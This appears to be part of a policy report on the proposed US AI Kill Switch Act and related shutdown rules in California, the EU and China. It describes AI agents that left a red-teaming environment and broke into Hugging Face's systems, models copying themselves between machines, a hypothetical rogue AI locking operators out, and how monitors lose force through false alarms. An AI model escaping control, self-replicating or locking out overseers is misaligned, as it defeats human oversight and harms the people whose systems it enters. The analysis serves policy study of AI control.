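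### Two incidents the bill might not have covered

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June shutdown and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but its text does not fit either case well.

Under the bill, a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the exclusion for "other structured testing" contains no such condition. The research prototype would also have had no outside users or revenue from them.

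The date of the text may explain the mismatch. The version Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

The June case involved models with advanced hacking abilities. A malicious user could do harm with those abilities, but a model that does what such a user asks is not disobeying its operator or hiding from a monitor. Unless something else had gone wrong, DHS could not have used the emergency power, and the government would still have needed the export law.

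The revenue test creates another gap. Read literally, it is based on what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so the most capable systems could fall outside the law in their first months. DHS could close this gap in the yearly update of the definitions that the bill requires.

If the law had covered OpenAI's tests, the 15 days might have started on 27 June, when an alert led staff to agents probing the research network. The report to DHS would then have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, almost two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

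DHS would not have to wait for the company's report, and someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI understood what had happened. But DHS would probably not have known which company to order to stop, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew until 20 July that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

### What an order to a developer achieves once copies spread

At stage 1, an order under the bill could stop every copy, because the developer controls all the machines. It could also force a reluctant developer to act, which a technical switch under the developer's control cannot do.

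At stage 2, the order would reach some outside machines but not others. The bill might cover a cloud company that sells access to the model, if the company earns enough from those sales. It would not cover a university or hospital whose servers the system had broken into, and it gives DHS no power to switch off those servers. The authorities would need the owners' consent or another law. In the PlugX case, the FBI cleaned thousands of computers under nine court warrants, but the operation took about five months.

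The bill barely applies to stage 3. A developer that only publishes weights for download may not count as offering a hosted service. Even if it does, it can stop only its own copies. Most people running the model would fall far below the revenue threshold.

Many small models would also fall below the cost threshold. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

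Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 performing 400 trillion useful calculations per second would need 4.5 million hours. At $2.50 to $4 an hour, that would cost $11 million to $18 million. A model of this size copied itself from machine to machine in Palisade's tests, yet the final training run would cost less than a fifth of the threshold. Experiments before that run would add to the cost, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

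At stage 4 there may be nobody the government can order to shut the system down, so it could turn to those who run the networks instead. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the US President to close or take control of wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. Nobody has tested whether a runaway AI system would count as a threat of war, and an order to American companies would not bind networks abroad.

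### California's attempts

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu's bill. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training, the model, and all modified versions that the developer controlled.

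Critics had warned that no developer of an open-weight model could promise to stop other people's copies. Limiting the duty to versions under the developer's control answered that objection, but it also meant the duty did not cover a runaway system that had left the developer's control, when it is hardest to stop.

A less famous part of SB 1047 covered companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines that customer used to train or run models. This would have given someone other than the developer a second switch. It would have worked at stage 2 for large known customers, but not for a system using small amounts of computing power at many companies.

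Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection.

A narrower California law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it does not require an off switch. The shorter deadline is much better suited to a system that is still spreading, and the federal bill has no similar deadline.

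In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown duty with an executive order asking for recommendations. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They are considering whether to require an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models and place independent inspectors inside the companies. Inspectors could help with the problem that delayed OpenAI, since they might recognise an emergency that staff had dismissed.

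### Rules in Congress, Europe and China

At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be in the leadership of a House with a Democratic majority.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the introduced version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's proposed inspectors might fall under that ban. In November a sponsor published a summary of a different version, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

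Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in the AI Emergency Button Act, which would make developers of advanced models install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the dangers, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

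Paul's example is a fair criticism of a loosely worded mandate, but it applies less to the Kill Switch Act, whose cost and revenue tests would exempt almost all medical software. A hospital program built on a covered model would still stop working if DHS ordered that model shut down.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people who oversee one must be able to interrupt it with a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This would help a company halt one faulty product, but it does not help anyone find or stop copies on other people's machines. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses.

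Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the Commission itself to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall is feasible for a hosted model but not for published weights.

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content to stop the model from producing and transmitting it, correct the problem and report it. The provider must also restrict or cut off users who break the law. China's 2025 national AI safety framework recommends circuit breakers and central controls for extreme situations, but it is not binding. The binding duty mainly concerns a model's output to users, and it is also a means of censorship because Chinese law prohibits much political speech.

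In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. They did not specify who would stop a system that was already running. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it is voluntary and does not give an official the legal power to order a shutdown.

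| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department, by restricting foreign access | In force, and used in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, with the company carrying out the order | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Not passed; blocked in the Senate in September |
| California SB 1047 | The developer, or the operator of a large computing cluster | Vetoed in 2024 |
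| California SB 53 | Nobody; it requires reports | In force |
| California executive order | Nobody yet; it asks for recommendations | In force, with advisers at work |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | Law; Commission proposed a delay from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | In force |
| China's generative AI rules | The provider, under official supervision | In force |
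| Seoul commitments and White House accord | The companies | Voluntary |

### Why people may wait too long

A legal power to stop a system helps only if someone uses it early. Vermeer's remark to Hall, that incentives run against using a kill switch, applies first to the developer. Suppose that a shutdown would cost a developer $10 million and prevent a runaway system from doing $1 billion of damage. If the developer expects to pay only $100 million of that damage, with the rest falling on other people, it will break even when the chance of a real emergency reaches

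10 ÷ 100 = 10%

For society as a whole, the figure is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. Between 1% and 10%, the developer has a financial reason to wait even though everyone else would want it to act. Making developers pay for more of the damage they cause would narrow this gap without giving the government a shutdown switch.

If the shutdown would also cost the system's users $40 million, society would break even at 5% rather than 1%. As more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a model, people need stronger evidence before stopping it is worthwhile, even if the model is no safer. The Kill Switch Act's option of switching to a backup or an earlier version would lower this cost, but the backup would have to be independent. An earlier version of the same model might have the same fault, and a system that had taken over the developer's machines might also control the backup.

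False alarms make an alert weaker evidence of an emergency than it looks. A monitor that watches 100,000 agent runs a day and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them would produce 100 false alarms a day. If a real emergency occurs once every ten days, staff will see 1,000 false alarms for each real one and will learn to assume that alerts are false. A second, independent check that rejects 99% of the false alarms would reduce the ratio to ten to one, but it takes time. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy will become 64 during a six-hour investigation.

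One solution is for software to pause a single run at every alert, and for a person to check the alert and then decide whether to stop everything. Pausing one run for half an hour disrupts little. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a version of this. This approach works while the copies are on the developer's machines. Once they have spread, nobody can pause the suspicious ones without much disruption while deciding what to do.

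Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, argues in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers their competitors cannot. That gives developers a commercial reason to build and advertise a switch, but little reason to use it on a profitable model when the evidence is unclear.

Officials would face a similar imbalance, because far more people would notice the outage that followed a shutdown order than the disaster the order had prevented.

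In an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times and reported on in 2025, players acted as senior US national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks on infrastructure. It was hard for them to commit to a strategy without knowing who was behind the attacks. They could threaten a foreign government with retaliation, but threats might have no effect on a runaway AI system, and the United States might need help stopping it from the same government it would otherwise threaten.

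Four runs of a role-playing exercise cannot show how real officials would behave, but the same uncertainty arose in the July incident, when Hugging Face could not tell whose model was attacking it. A government that doesn't know whose model is responsible can start with measures that make sense in any case, such as isolating the affected machines and replacing stolen passwords, but an order to shut down a model is useless if it goes to the wrong developer.

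Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), divides the work into detecting an incident, escalating it to the people who can decide, and containing it. Governments and developers would agree beforehand on what counts as loss of control, which signs require a warning, and whom to warn. A false alarm could still do harm, but people would not have to argue about definitions while copies spread. At OpenAI, staff findings were slow to reach the leaders responsible for incidents, which suggests that escalation deserves the most attention.

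Legislators also hesitate. Before the Senate considered Kennedy's bill, Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Republican senators for regulating AI (WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage and has not moved Congress to require an off switch. A shock large enough to persuade Congress might come from a system that had already spread too widely for the bill to stop it.

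### The case against giving governments this power

A government that can shut down dangerous AI systems could also shut down ones it finds inconvenient. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered Internet providers to disconnect during mass protests, and most of the country was offline for about five days. As people come to rely on AI models for news and advice, a government could silence critics by shutting down the models they use. It could also shut down a favoured company's competitors. If the remaining systems were secretly loyal to the country's leaders, a shutdown order could help those leaders stay in power.

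Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first point and less clear on the others. One especially broad clause would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that DHS identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. DHS could order such a suspension only after a covered incident, and only in proportion to it. But the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe many ordinary malfunctions, so an official who wanted to find a covered incident might easily do so.

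The bill includes safeguards. DHS would have to report each order to Congress. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, and DHS would have five days to answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days.

These checks all come after the shutdown. Asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order, and if DHS did not reply in time, the request would fail. The bill does not set a deadline for the report to Congress, require a judge's approval or make orders expire. Acting first and reviewing later is reasonable if copies could double every hour, since an order that waited for a hearing might come too late. It is harder to justify for an order that is still in force a month later. Under US court rules, an emergency restraining order that a judge grants without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. A similar limit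 here would hardly delay a shutdown, because DHS could still act first and would then have two weeks to persuade a judge to extend the order.

Attackers might also want to control the switch. The Washington Examiner article opposing the bill describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A software switch on those servers would then fail, and an attacker who took control of it could shut down every service that relied on the model. The article presents this as an argument against compulsory switches, but it is at least as good an argument for keeping the switch separate from the system it controls, with its own credentials and a physical means of cutting the power.

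The switch's vulnerability to attack also depends on who operates it. Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so an intruder at DHS would still have to deceive people at the company. Those staff would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine, such as a digital signature and a call to a known number. A direct government connection to every developer would be faster, but someone who stole access to it could disable all of their models. Kennedy's bill avoids government control altogether, but it leaves the decision to the companies with the strongest reasons to wait.

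Opponents of a new law also have to consider that the government can already shut down AI models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down two models without any of the Kill Switch Act's procedures. It would keep that power whether or not the bill passes, because the bill in its present form does not restrict the use of export controls for this purpose.
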